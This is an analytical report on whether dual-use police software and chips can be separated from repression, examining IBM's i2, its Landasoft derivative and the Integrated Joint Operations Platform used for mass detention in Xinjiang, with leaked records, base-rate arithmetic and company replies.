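# Whether dual-use technology can be separated from its use in repression

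## Background on dual-use technology, police software and Xinjiang

Dual-use technology has both legitimate and harmful uses. Police analysis software is an example. The same program that helps a detective trace a fraud ring through bank transfers and phone records can help an official use travel records and neighbours' reports to identify people who pray. The code is the same in both cases, but the data and what the police do with the resulting names differ. The firms that make these tools and the governments that license their export face the practical problem of whether anyone can keep the first use while preventing the second.

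The best-documented recent case comes from Xinjiang, a region of north-west China and the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, reported that a former reseller of IBM's i2 police software had copied the software to build the platform that flagged people there for detention.

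### Two senses of dual use

*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, describes two meanings of "dual-use". European and American export rules apply the term to goods with both civil and military uses. A 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology applied it to techniques that can serve either human betterment or bioterrorism. A proposal from a research centre at the University of Maryland also included accidental harm.

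"Dual use" can mean having both civil and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Under the first definition, a program that a civilian police force buys for its own work has only a civil use, whatever the force does with it. This report uses the second definition because it covers repression.

The broader sense of "dual-use" gives a licensing officer little help because it covers too much. The legal scholar Kanetake points out that virtually anything has two uses, since a golf club can also be a bludgeon, and that export control is aimed only at the civil and military kind. The European Union has tried a middle course since 2021, with export rules for covert surveillance tools that might serve internal repression, as Wernick (2023) describes in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*.

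Scholars also disagree about what makes a technology dual-use. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, distinguishes three views, which attribute the duality to the object's properties, the user's intention or the social setting, and mostly favours the last. An engineer might design the duality away if it comes from the object, but can do little if it comes from the user, in which case control has to focus on who gets the technology.

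The harm at issue is mass repression, meaning state coercion of a whole group or of critics in general, such as detention without trial, movement bans and constant monitoring. Xinjiang is the example of repression of a whole group. As an example of repression of critics, Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, in eastern China, who petitioned against the seizure of their land. The police receive their train bookings, hotel stays and messages, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. The Yangs have tried to go to Beijing about twenty times in recent years, and men have seized them each time, often before they left.

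### What police analysis software does

The core technique is link analysis, in which software takes records from separate files (calls, payments, addresses, vehicle registrations) and draws them as a network, with each person, phone or account as a point and each call or transfer as a line. An investigator who starts with one phone number from a fraud complaint can see which numbers it called, which of those share an address, and which single account connects two groups that otherwise have no contact. Doing this on paper takes weeks. Police forces use such software against drug trafficking and organised crime, and banks and insurers use similar tools against fraud. Kang notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 sharply raised demand, after one researcher claimed that public records alone would have exposed the connections between the hijackers.

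A suspect's network grows quickly as an investigator follows contacts outwards. If each person has 50 contacts and few of them overlap, the first step adds 50 people and the second adds up to 2,450 more. Nearly all of them will have done nothing wrong. This does limited damage in an ordinary inquiry, because the detective is investigating a particular crime and drops people who have no connection to it.

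Predictive policing uses data to pick out people or places for police attention before anyone knows of a crime, so the search begins with the whole population and narrows by category or score. Kang reports that administrators in Xinjiang sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often on a 100-point scale with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. The software there attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" and "studied abroad". A fraud unit also tags and scores people, and its software would need no new function to do this to Uyghurs, only a different list of things that count against a person.

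The Xinjiang government does not accept that this is a different use. It told AP that it uses surveillance technology to prevent terrorism and crime, that it targets no ethnic group, and that Western countries do the same. So the label "legitimate" is in dispute, and a buyer asked about the purpose will answer "counter-terrorism". The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), offers a way to judge the claim, which is to examine whether the signs that Chinese officials treat as extremist have any demonstrated connection with terrorism. It found the officials' methods simplistic, subjective and apparently without empirical support.

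### The campaign in Xinjiang

In July 2009 riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, after images spread of a Uyghur man lynched at a toy factory. According to Kang, hundreds of people died. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told AP that officials blamed the failure to foresee the riots on their inability to identify separatists and extremists. Police databases were not connected to one another, and the government set out to merge them with the records of banks, railways and phone companies.

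The government launched what it called a "Strike Hard" campaign in May 2014, after further attacks that included a bombing at Urumqi's railway station hours after a visit by Xi Jinping. According to a 2019 government white paper, the authorities had since 2014 arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities.

Mass detention followed, beginning in late 2016. According to OHCHR, the wave of referrals to what the government calls Vocational Education and Training Centres began in April 2017, about eighteen months before regional law provided for such centres. A leaked spreadsheet from one district, the Karakax List, gives the reasons for 311 referrals. The reasons include wearing a veil or beard, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. The number of people in Xinjiang whom the ordinary courts sentenced to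 more than five years, including life terms and death sentences, also rose, from 8,136 in 2016 to 86,655 in 2017.

The number of people held in the camps is uncertain. China has never published a total, and told a UN committee in 2019 that it could not, because people were "continuously coming and going". The usual figure is one million, which *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?* (Batke, 2019) traces to two calculations. Adrian Zenz, a social scientist, used a leaked police table that listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. He calculated that 12.3 percent of adults were detained in the 27 counties where minorities form the great majority. He rounded this down to 10 percent, halved it for areas with a Han Chinese majority, and applied the two rates to the whole region. (The counts Batke gives for those 27 counties, 693,273 detainees among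 4.45 million adults, come to about 15.6 percent.) Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a group in Washington, had much less data. It asked eight Uyghurs from eight villages how many of their neighbours had gone. The average was 12.8 percent, which the group rounded to 10 to reach an estimate of 1.1 million.

Eight villages is a very small sample, and the leaked table has gaps. But the two methods share no data and give similar estimates, and satellite images and government spending records are consistent with a system of that size. Batke judges the figure credible but not precise, which seems right. Zenz (2019), in *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts*, later widened the range to between 900,000 and 1.8 million, or 7.7 to 15.4 percent of minority adults. He called this estimate speculative, and it covers everyone who had passed through any form of extrajudicial internment since spring 2017, a larger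 group than those interned on a given day. OHCHR would not confirm any total, concluding only that the camps held a substantial proportion of the Uyghur and other mostly Muslim population, at least between 2017 and 2019.

China rejects the whole account, but the details of its position have changed. Its representatives told the UN in August 2018 that re-education centres did not exist. By October the regional government had written them into law, and officials then described them as schools that trainees could leave at will. In December 2019 the region's chairman announced that all trainees had graduated. OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been in detention or had worked in the facilities. None of the former detainees described being able to leave, or even to go home for a visit. OHCHR could not establish whether the centres had closed. China firmly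 opposed the publication of OHCHR's assessment, according to The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position*. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson in October 2026 calling the related charge of forced labour a "lie of the century".

The campaign continues. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) describes expanding sites believed to hold hundreds of thousands of people. Satellite images show buildings and walls, so the number of people inside is an inference. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression amounting to crimes against humanity. In its summary of that statement, the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* puts the number of people still in prison in the hundreds of thousands.

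### Where separation might happen

There are four points at which a maker, a seller or a government might try to divide the benign use from the repressive one.

A maker could try to separate a program from repression by designing it so that it cannot sort people by religion or ethnicity. The Karakax List shows the limits of this approach. Applying for a passport was enough to get someone sent to a camp, and a filter on religious data would not exclude passport applications, which contain no information about religion.

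At the point of sale, the supplier or a licensing authority decides who may have the product. To do so, they need to know who will finally operate it (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use). Often only a reseller, a separate firm licensed to sell the maker's product, deals with the buyer.

A supplier can still withdraw after a sale by no longer selling to, serving or supporting the buyer. Withdrawal works only to the extent that the buyer cannot replace the product with a copy, a rival's product or one of its own.

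The last possibility is unmaking, which means removing a technology, or the ability to make it, from everyone and not only from one buyer. This does not separate legitimate use from repression, because the detective investigating fraud and the camp official both lose the program. The case for unmaking therefore has to be that the harm outweighs a benefit everyone agrees is real.

How much a supplier can do after handing over a technology depends on its form. If the buyer has an installed copy of a program, the supplier can refuse updates and technical help, but the copy keeps running. CSIS's *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, a Washington think tank's explainer on the October 2019 trade restrictions, notes that American firms typically cannot send even software updates to a blacklisted buyer. If the buyer has hardware such as servers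 and chips, the supplier can withhold repairs, spare parts and replacements, but the machines keep working until they wear out. A hosted service runs on the supplier's own computers, so the supplier can end the buyer's use at once by closing the account. If the supplier has published knowledge or the downloadable parameters ("weights") of an AI model, it can decline to publish the next version but can do nothing about copies already out.

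Each of these limits has a practical complication. When a maker stops servicing its products, other firms can take over. Kang found that contracts to maintain older IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common in Chinese policing, often with third parties. IBM told AP that any abuse of its older systems would be "entirely outside of IBM's control". Being able to close an account helps little if nobody checks who holds it. Landasoft, the former IBM reseller, opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2018, after more than two years of holding contracts with the Xinjiang police. Amazon said Landasoft used very little of its service, and not for the Xinjiang software. Hähnel observes that knowledge crosses borders almost freely, especially the tacit knowledge people carry in their heads. Patent law even requires inventors to publish. Wernick explains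 that European examiners cannot refuse a patent just because someone might abuse the invention, and argues that publication at least opens surveillance methods to public scrutiny.

A large police system combines hardware, software and methods. The one in Xinjiang ran on American database software and chips, and its approach was also imported. "These concepts all came from the West," a former police official from the region told AP. A measure that restricts only one of the three leaves the police with the others.

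### Kinds of evidence

Leaked records give the closest view of what police did with a product. AP used tens of thousands of leaked emails and confidential documents, along with procurement notices and more than 100 interviews. Leaks are partial and hard to authenticate, so OHCHR never based a finding on a leaked file alone. Even a complete and authentic leak cannot show what the police would have done without the product. Court and company files add what managers knew and when, but a lawsuit examines one firm at a time, and a company that reports no record of a sale may not have checked where its reseller sold the product.

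Statistical studies can compare many places, but they have trouble identifying causes. A government that fears unrest tends to buy cameras and arrest critics at the same time, so a correlation between the two does not show that the cameras led to the arrests. The effect of export rules is hard to judge because a licensing authority knows which sales it blocked but seldom learns what the buyer obtained instead. Cases in which a supplier withdrew are better evidence of whether buyers find substitutes, though there are few of them and the buyers differ a great deal in what they can build for themselves.

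Of the evidence used here, only the tests of AI models come from controlled experiments. Researchers can change the safeguards and observe the effect, but the people who attack a model in a test rarely have the staff, money and patience of a state security ministry. Philosophical argument can settle what would count as separating two uses and who is responsible when separation fails, but not how often separation succeeds. Nearly all the evidence on unmaking a technology is historical. The best-known cases, such as chemical weapons, involve factories and stockpiles that inspectors can visit, whereas a program can be stored on a memory stick.

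## Leaked records on IBM's i2 software in Xinjiang

i2 started in Cambridge, England, in 1990 as a small company that made charting software for criminal investigators. Its main program, Analyst's Notebook, spread from police forces to armies and fraud departments in well over a hundred countries. The company had two other owners before IBM completed its purchase in October 2011, without disclosing the price, as InsuranceNewsNet's *IBM Closes Acquisition Of Software Company I2* (2011) reported.

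Chinese police already wanted this kind of tool. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the Ministry of Public Security took up "intelligence-led policing" in 2003, a British model from the 1990s that centres police decisions on the analysis of pooled records. IBM was courting Chinese officials before it owned i2. Kang found an IBM pamphlet from August 2009, a month after the Urumqi riots, that cited the riots and promised to help prevent trouble before it happened. After acquiring i2, IBM licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai firm, to sell the program to Chinese police. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) traces IBM's dealings with Landasoft and its affiliates back to the 2000s.

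Resellers then sold i2 widely. Based on leaked emails, the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* lists the Xinjiang police among the buyers in the 2010s, along with other police units and the Ministry of State Security, China's secret police.

IBM says it ended its relations with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. In April 2015 Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, saw Landasoft advertising its own software, much like i2, at a closed trade exhibition in the region. The firm said the software could be used to detain extremists before they caused trouble. One of its project managers described the platform as "developed based on i2" in an email that AP later obtained. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn. The mass detentions began about a year later, some two years after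 IBM says it ended relations with the firm.

IBM sold i2 to N. Harris Computer Corporation, part of the Toronto-listed Constellation Software, effective 1 January 2022, according to IBM's *i2 Analyst's Notebook_9.3.1* notice. Harris took over customer support and runs i2 as a separate business, which i2 Group's *Harris Acquires i2 Product Portfolio from IBM* describes as serving defence, police and maritime security. Neither announcement mentions the ban on sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, and one owner's ban does not automatically bind the next.

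### How link analysis works

In an invented example, the police have phone records, bank transfers, an address register and hotel bookings that mention six people called Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Ella and Finn. An investigator can't learn much from any one of these four files.

The software first matches identities, linking the phone number in the call log and the account holder in the bank's file to one person, Carla. It then draws a line between any two people who share a record. Ana, Ben and Carla have all phoned one another. Carla has sent money to Dev. Dev and Ella live at the same address, and Finn has shared hotel bookings with both of them. That makes seven lines among six people.

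The investigator picks a starting point, say Ana, and works outwards. Ben and Carla are one step away, Dev is two steps away, and Ella and Finn are three. The drawing also shows two tight groups of three, joined by a single line between Carla and Dev, which nobody could see in the separate files. A standard way to measure a person's importance in a network is to count the pairs of other people whose shortest route runs through that person. The five people other than Carla form ten pairs, and for six of those pairs (Ana or Ben with Dev, Ella or Finn) the shortest route runs through Carla. Dev also scores six, and the other four people score zero.

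Nothing so far depends on what the police are investigating. The table gives two readings of the same drawing.

| What the software finds | In a fraud inquiry | In an inquiry into religion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla phone one another | Callers who share a list of victims | Friends who agree when to meet |
| Carla sends money to Dev | Proceeds on their way to a launderer | A contribution towards books |
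| Dev and Ella share an address | The flat where the ring keeps its bank cards | The home where the group prays |
| Finn travels with Dev and Ella | Trips to withdraw cash | A pilgrimage |
| Carla and Dev connect the two halves | The organisers, to arrest first | The teachers, to detain first |

An engineer who saw only the code could not tell which inquiry it was used for. The inquiries differ in the traits that count against a person, which determine where the search starts, and in what happens to the people it finds. The fraud detective starts from a complaint, drops Finn if the hotel bookings turn out to be holidays, and eventually has to prove a theft in court. An official looking for unauthorised prayer can act without a victim or a court.

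*Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority*, a 2021 Intercept article on a leaked police database from Urumqi, describes a similar case. The police system had issued an order to investigate a WeChat group that offered free travel, because many of its 200 or so members were relatives of prisoners. Officers found one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They recorded that his behaviour was good and that they had no suspicion of him, but they still confiscated his phone and had the neighbourhood monitor his household. Judging by their notes, they did so because his eldest sister had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group five months before.

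### What a fairly accurate flag does to a whole population

Police who search everyone face a statistical problem that police who search a few hundred people mostly avoid. In an invented example, a region has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. A flag picks out 90 percent of the planners and wrongly picks out 1 percent of everyone else, which would be a very good result for any tool that predicts behaviour.

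The flag catches 900 planners. It also catches 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 adults, which is 99,990 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 100,890 names on the police's list belongs to a planner. If engineers cut the false alarms tenfold, to 0.1 percent, the list would still include about eleven innocent people for each planner.

Suppose a detective uses a flag with the original error rates on 200 people connected with a fraud complaint, 10 of whom belong to the ring. It flags nine of the ten and about two of the other 190, so nine of the roughly eleven people flagged belong to the ring.

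The share of flagged people who are guilty is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of guilty people among those the police search, *s* is the share of guilty people the software flags, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. The software is equally accurate in both examples, so *s* and *f* stay the same, while *p* rises from one in 10,000 to one in 20. The difference in results comes from the decision to search everybody, and the maker cannot remove it with a better version of the software.

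A second check by hand could still clear most innocent people if officers let them go when they found nothing. But in the leaked *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), officials told local authorities in Xinjiang that if they could not yet rule out a suspicion of terrorism, they must put the person in "concentrated training" and continue screening. Under that rule, innocent people have to prove that they are not terrorists.

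The Intercept quotes a police report on mass checks in an Urumqi precinct of some 30,000 residents. In one week of 2018, officers searched 2,057 phones, ran 935 face scans and found no suspects, roughly the result expected from the arithmetic.

The calculation is strong evidence against the Chinese government's claim that it was targeting terrorists precisely, but the calculation matters much less if the aim was to suppress religious life and foreign contacts. Praying at home and phoning relatives in Turkey are common, and police records identify these activities well, so a list of people who do them would contain few mistakes. The system could therefore be an efficient tool of repression even if it identified terrorists poorly.

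### How the platform in Xinjiang worked

The names came from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combined personal data on the region's residents and flagged people for officers to question or detain. Outsiders have learned about it from several sources. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officers used to communicate with the system, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Kang's team had a copy of Landasoft's software and spoke to 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. Leaked bulletins contain the authorities' own weekly figures.

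The platform drew its data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters, sensors that read the identifiers of passing phones, and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up. Officers on home visits added details by hand, including a person's blood type, height and political affiliation. The platform linked these records by national identity number, using the same kind of matching that identified Carla from a phone number and a bank account.

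The rules that picked people out were mostly simple. Human Rights Watch describes them as conditional statements, such as one to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Other rules caught people who used more electricity than normal, whose phone had gone "off-grid", who had stayed abroad too long, or who used any of 51 listed internet tools, including WhatsApp. In the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), officials passed on a list of at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card.

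Most of these rules mention neither religion nor ethnicity, as Human Rights Watch points out, so a filter on religious data would have left them in place. But the Urumqi database, which came from one of Landasoft's own reporting products, contained a search marker that grouped Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts. The Intercept found no marker for Han Chinese.

When someone matched a rule, the system tagged them, and administrators questioned them, worked out a risk score and decided whether to detain them. The app treated people as a problem if they were related to someone who had left the country, could not be reached or had opened a new phone account.

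Officials then sent out the names as alerts. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher officials had put in charge of her apartment building, told AP that in May 2017 she watched a young official click a button labelled "Push Alert". The screen filled with the names of people the police would detain and question. Officers in the field received "missions" on their phones, with a form to fill in about the person's relatives, bank account, car and travel. At checkpoints the app gave them three options: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or make an arrest at once. It also scored them on how well they completed their tasks.

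According to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform sent 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" to four prefectures in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. Local officials reported that they had sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training", detained 706 on criminal grounds, and placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They had not yet been able to detain another 5,508. These categories add up to about 400 fewer than the total, and the prefectures' own counts of names add up to 200 more, so the figures are approximate, at least in the English translation. Even so, about two-thirds of the people flagged lost their liberty within days.

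The breakdown by prefecture shows how much depended on local officials. Kashgar received 16,354 of the names, sent 11,165 people to the camps and reported no criminal detentions. Hotan received 3,282 names from the same platform in the same week and detained 542 people as criminal suspects, about one in six. Kashgar's officials either had nobody to charge or found it easier to send people to the camps than to prosecute them.

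The committee also told officials to take harsher measures against people with more tags, and to rate everyone in a group as more dangerous if its members had many tags. Officials reported that some flagged people were dead, had moved away or did not match their identity documents. The committee called these cases "risks within risks" and treated them as grounds for a more intense search.

A list of more than 2,000 Uyghur detainees from Aksu prefecture, dated late 2018, gives the reasons for each person's detention. Human Rights Watch found that the platform had picked out most of them for their links to other people, through relationships, communications, or travelling or staying with someone the authorities already suspected. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed for connections to "sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds.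 Human Rights Watch phoned the number, and her sister answered.

About a tenth of the entries gave terrorism or extremism as the reason, with no allegation that anyone had committed, plotted or supported violence. About four in five of those people were listed as relatives of a detainee or of someone who had downloaded or shared forbidden recordings.

The software made it possible to process a whole population, but the size of the campaign followed from political targets, and officials did more than carry out a computer's orders. Abliz told AP that police officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and often obeyed the lists out of fear. But an official who spoke to Human Rights Watch in 2019 described quotas for arrests. He and his colleagues filled them with drunkards, street fighters and people they considered lazy, whom they then accused of extremism. He said that later, worn out by the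 number of checks, they would ask a villager a leading question about working in the fields and record that all was well. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to repair a software bug so that the police could release hundreds of people whom the program had classed as high-risk.

### Who built what

Published accounts differ on who built the IJOP. Human Rights Watch attributes it to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. Procurement notices list a CETC subsidiary as the supplier, and CETC announced at a press conference in March 2016 that it had won a government contract for a big data program to predict terrorism. Another company, then wholly owned by CETC, made the phone app. Kang names Landasoft and reports that its i2-like software "powered" the IJOP.

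Both can be right, because the IJOP was more a collection of databases, analysis tools and phone apps than a single program. CETC probably supplied the platform and the officers' app, while Landasoft supplied software that the police used to compile dossiers, attach tags, display relationships and push alerts. The Urumqi database fits this division. It came from Landasoft's reporting product, sold as iTap, but the documents in it treat the IJOP as a separate system that sends orders to local police. The police phones had one app for submitting reports and another that linked to the IJOP.

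None of these investigations describes a contract between CETC and Landasoft, so Landasoft may have been CETC's subcontractor or may have dealt with the police independently. Human Rights Watch never connected to the central system, which it called largely a black box. AP's wording also leaves unclear how much of the platform would have stopped working without Landasoft's part. It is therefore safer to say that an important component of the IJOP derived from i2 than that IBM's software ran the camps, though a newspaper reader could easily come away believing the stronger claim.

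CETC has also taken the IJOP design outside Xinjiang. In January 2020 it had a contract worth about 281 million yuan, or nearly 43 million dollars, for an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many of China's Hui Muslims live. Human Rights Watch found the procurement document but could not establish how the police there use the system. Nothing in the document connects the system with Landasoft or i2.

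### IBM's replies

IBM told AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and knew of no dealings between Landasoft and Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau, the regional police. It said that its ban on selling to the police in Tibet and Xinjiang dates from 2015, and that it has no record of any i2 sale to the Xinjiang bureau. It also said it has complied with all past and present laws, sanctions and export controls, and it called any relationship it may have had with Chinese government agencies "old, stale interactions". IBM says that if someone is abusing older systems today, it does not know of the abuse, did not contemplate it when it sold the systems, and cannot control it.

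Much of this is compatible with what AP found. A company that sells through resellers may have a record of Landasoft's order but none of the police bureau that ended up with the software, so "no record" and "sold to Xinjiang police" can both be true. The timing also favours IBM. It had broken with Landasoft before the firm signed its 2015 contracts, and its regional ban came at least a year before the mass detentions. No published email shows IBM staff helping Landasoft copy i2 or knowing about the copying.

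Other facts weaken the defence. In its 2009 pamphlet IBM offered technology for preventing unrest and used the Xinjiang riots as the selling point, so it had considered preventive policing in that region as a use. The ban covered two regions, and IBM went on promoting i2 in the rest of China. The Associated Press found that IBM held a conference on i2 in Beijing in 2018, and that an IBM marketing presentation, apparently from the same year, named the internet police of Shanghai and Guangzhou as users. IBM used the phrase "decades ago" about its older dealings with Chinese agencies in general, including work on the Golden Shield, China's national programme to digitise police work, and not about i2 in particular. The phrase fits i2 poorly, since IBM bought the product in 2011 and sold it in 2022.

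The most serious criticism is that IBM may not have asked who its reseller's customers were. A firm that licenses a reseller to supply police forces can require it to report each final customer. If IBM did so, its records should show whether Landasoft sold to Xinjiang. If it did not, the record is missing because of how IBM chose to sell. AP's articles do not establish whether IBM required such reports.

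Amazon and Microsoft could answer questions about Landasoft in more detail, because it had used their machines. A supplier of installed software has no comparable log. Leaked emails show that Landasoft opened its 2018 accounts with the two companies hoping to sell cloud products to police. Amazon could measure how little of its service Landasoft had used. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft retired in 2021, and that any Landasoft data had been deleted. But neither company appears to have noticed at the time who the customer was, and a company is unlikely to notice this when customers sign themselves up. Landasoft also bought software from Pivotal, an American cloud company, while the detentions were under way.

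### How far the leaks can be trusted

AP's three-year investigation drew on more than 20,000 Landasoft emails and a large database, which freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained from an intermediary who would not be named. She and AP's reporters searched the phone numbers in them and compared the contents with public information. Chinese corporate records independently confirmed that Landasoft had been an i2 reseller. Three outside experts judged a separate leak, classified government blueprints from a military contractor, to be authentic. Kang does not report a similar outside opinion on the Landasoft emails, so their authenticity rests on AP's own checks. Grauer also wrote The Intercept's 2021 article, so the Urumqi database and the emails may have reached her by related routes and should not count as two wholly independent leaks.

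When reporters asked about the leaked bulletins in 2019, the Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the international journalists' consortium that published them as the China Cables. Forging a single bulletin would be much easier than forging bulletins, a detainee list, a 52-gigabyte police database and a working phone app that all describe the same system.

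The Aksu List has also passed tests that a forger would struggle to anticipate. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 names as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched a public blacklist run by China's top court, about the same rate as for the Karakax List. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. However, a search of the court verdict database for 20 people whose crimes the list recorded found nothing, though that database is far from complete.

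Even authentic material can mislead. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that the IJOP app used face recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, because its investigators found Face++ code in the app. Megvii checked its access logs and replied that nobody had ever actively used the account. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not work and published a correction. A company's name inside a system shows that somebody once meant to use its product, but not that the product was ever used.

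The evidence on i2 is stronger, because Landasoft staff wrote, while selling their software, that they had copied i2 and adapted it for the Chinese market. AP also obtained diagrams of phone contacts drawn by both programs. *America brought 'predictive policing' to China* (2025), a post on the American civil liberties site Papers, Please!, reproduces them side by side as evidence of deliberate imitation.

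"Copied" could mean several things. Landasoft may have built i2 components into its product, taken code, or written a new program that did the same job and looked the same. Kang reports that the platform used a proprietary visualisation system that i2 had developed, which suggests the first possibility, but the diagrams would fit any of them. What IBM could have done depends on which is true. If Landasoft's product relied on an i2 component, IBM could have revoked a licence and enforced its copyright. If Landasoft had only learned from years of selling i2 what such a program should do, then ending the relationship in 2014 would not have stopped it from making the product.

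The emails are most useful as evidence of intent. They show that Landasoft advertised software for detaining people before they had done anything, and that its engineers dealt directly with the program's effects on people in custody. A procurement notice, which records a buyer, a product and a price, would not have shown either.

### Would the police have managed without i2?

The emails cannot settle this, and the indirect evidence points both ways.

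Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told AP that China's capability had been "close to zero" before it bought American technology. Engineers said foreign software could not be replaced because of its performance and compatibility with existing systems, though AP's examples are server, database and cloud programs from Oracle, Microsoft and VMware, not i2. Landasoft's imitation of i2 also suggests that it had no equally good design of its own.

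However, much of what the IJOP did was technically simple. A rule that compares a car's driver with its registered owner needs little more than a joined database. Drawing a network of contacts is a standard computer science exercise, and CETC was a military contractor with plenty of engineers. The campaign also depended on human labour. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts.

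Other Chinese police forces had similar tools. Human Rights Watch has described Police Cloud, a system used outside Xinjiang and designed to find relationships "hidden" from the police, for example by analysing who stays in a hotel together. Police Cloud is good evidence that China could do without i2 only if it was developed separately. Its designers may well have had i2 to learn from, because IBM's resellers were supplying i2 to other Chinese police units in the same years.

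i2 probably saved Landasoft time and gave it a tested design, but the Xinjiang authorities would probably have found a substitute. It is unknown how long that would have taken. The timing matters because the police had Landasoft under contract a year before the detentions began, and a delay of two or three years would have lasted into the middle of the campaign.

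## Court and company files on other suppliers

IBM sold the same i2 program to police forces in many countries, and a reseller adapted it for the police in Xinjiang. Some other suppliers shipped only general-purpose chips, while others, according to people who sued them, designed systems for finding members of one religious movement. Companies cite this difference in their defense, arguing that the buyer of a standard product chooses how to use it. Much of the evidence comes from leaks, archives and lawsuits that ended before trial, so several of the most serious claims remain allegations.

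### Chips in Xinjiang's police computers

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first ones for video games and later found that they suit artificial intelligence, including face recognition. Like link analysis software, the chip works the same way whoever the police are looking for.

*Jensen Huang’s Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs* (Kashgar Times, 2026) describes how Nvidia and Intel chips powered the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, which the police used to process surveillance data from across Xinjiang. Sugon, a state-backed Chinese supercomputer maker, built the centre. The newsletter campaigns for Uyghurs and bases its account on a New York Times investigation from November 2020 and on letters that members of Congress then sent to the two chipmakers. Both companies told the newspaper that they had been unaware of any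 misuse.

That answer is believable for chips that another company bought and installed. Other dealings brought the chipmakers closer to the police. Kang found that Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI functions to camera systems used across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. The partnerships lasted until the American sanctions. In 2022 Nvidia posted on WeChat that two Chinese firms were using its chips to train patrol drones and software that identifies people by their walk. Nvidia told AP that those relationships had ended, that it makes no surveillance systems or software, and that it does not work with police in China. A company could truthfully say all this and still have helped camera makers use its chips, if it never dealt with their customers.

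On 1 December 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, under oath behind closed doors. According to Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia would sell chips to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, even if he knew the chips might be used for facial recognition of Uyghurs. "If it's legal for us to do so, we would do so," he said. Kashgar Times calls the session a deposition, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) calls it a transcribed interview.

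The chairmen's caption in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) is broader, describing Huang as willing to sell to a company involved in a genocide. Huang made the sale depend only on the law, which is evidence that learning of a repressive use would not by itself stop Nvidia from selling. He was answering a hypothetical question, so the exchange is not evidence that Alibaba has used Nvidia chips in this way.

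Huang also told the committees he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's chips and would defer to the government on them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which the majority party wrote. He said checking customers was the general counsel's job. A government that licenses exports relies heavily on exporters to find out who their customers are. If the exporter leaves the judgement to the government, nobody may ask what the police will do with the chips.

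### Products advertised for police control

Some companies sold general-purpose products but advertised them for police use. Kang found that Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on Dell's WeChat account in 2019. Seagate advertised hard drives as "tailor made" for AI video systems that help the police control "key persons", the official term for people on a watchlist. IBM, Oracle, HP and Esri, the maker of the ArcGIS mapping program, sold mapping software to the police that can show when a blacklisted Uyghur, Tibetan or dissident leaves a village or province. Esri denied any involvement.

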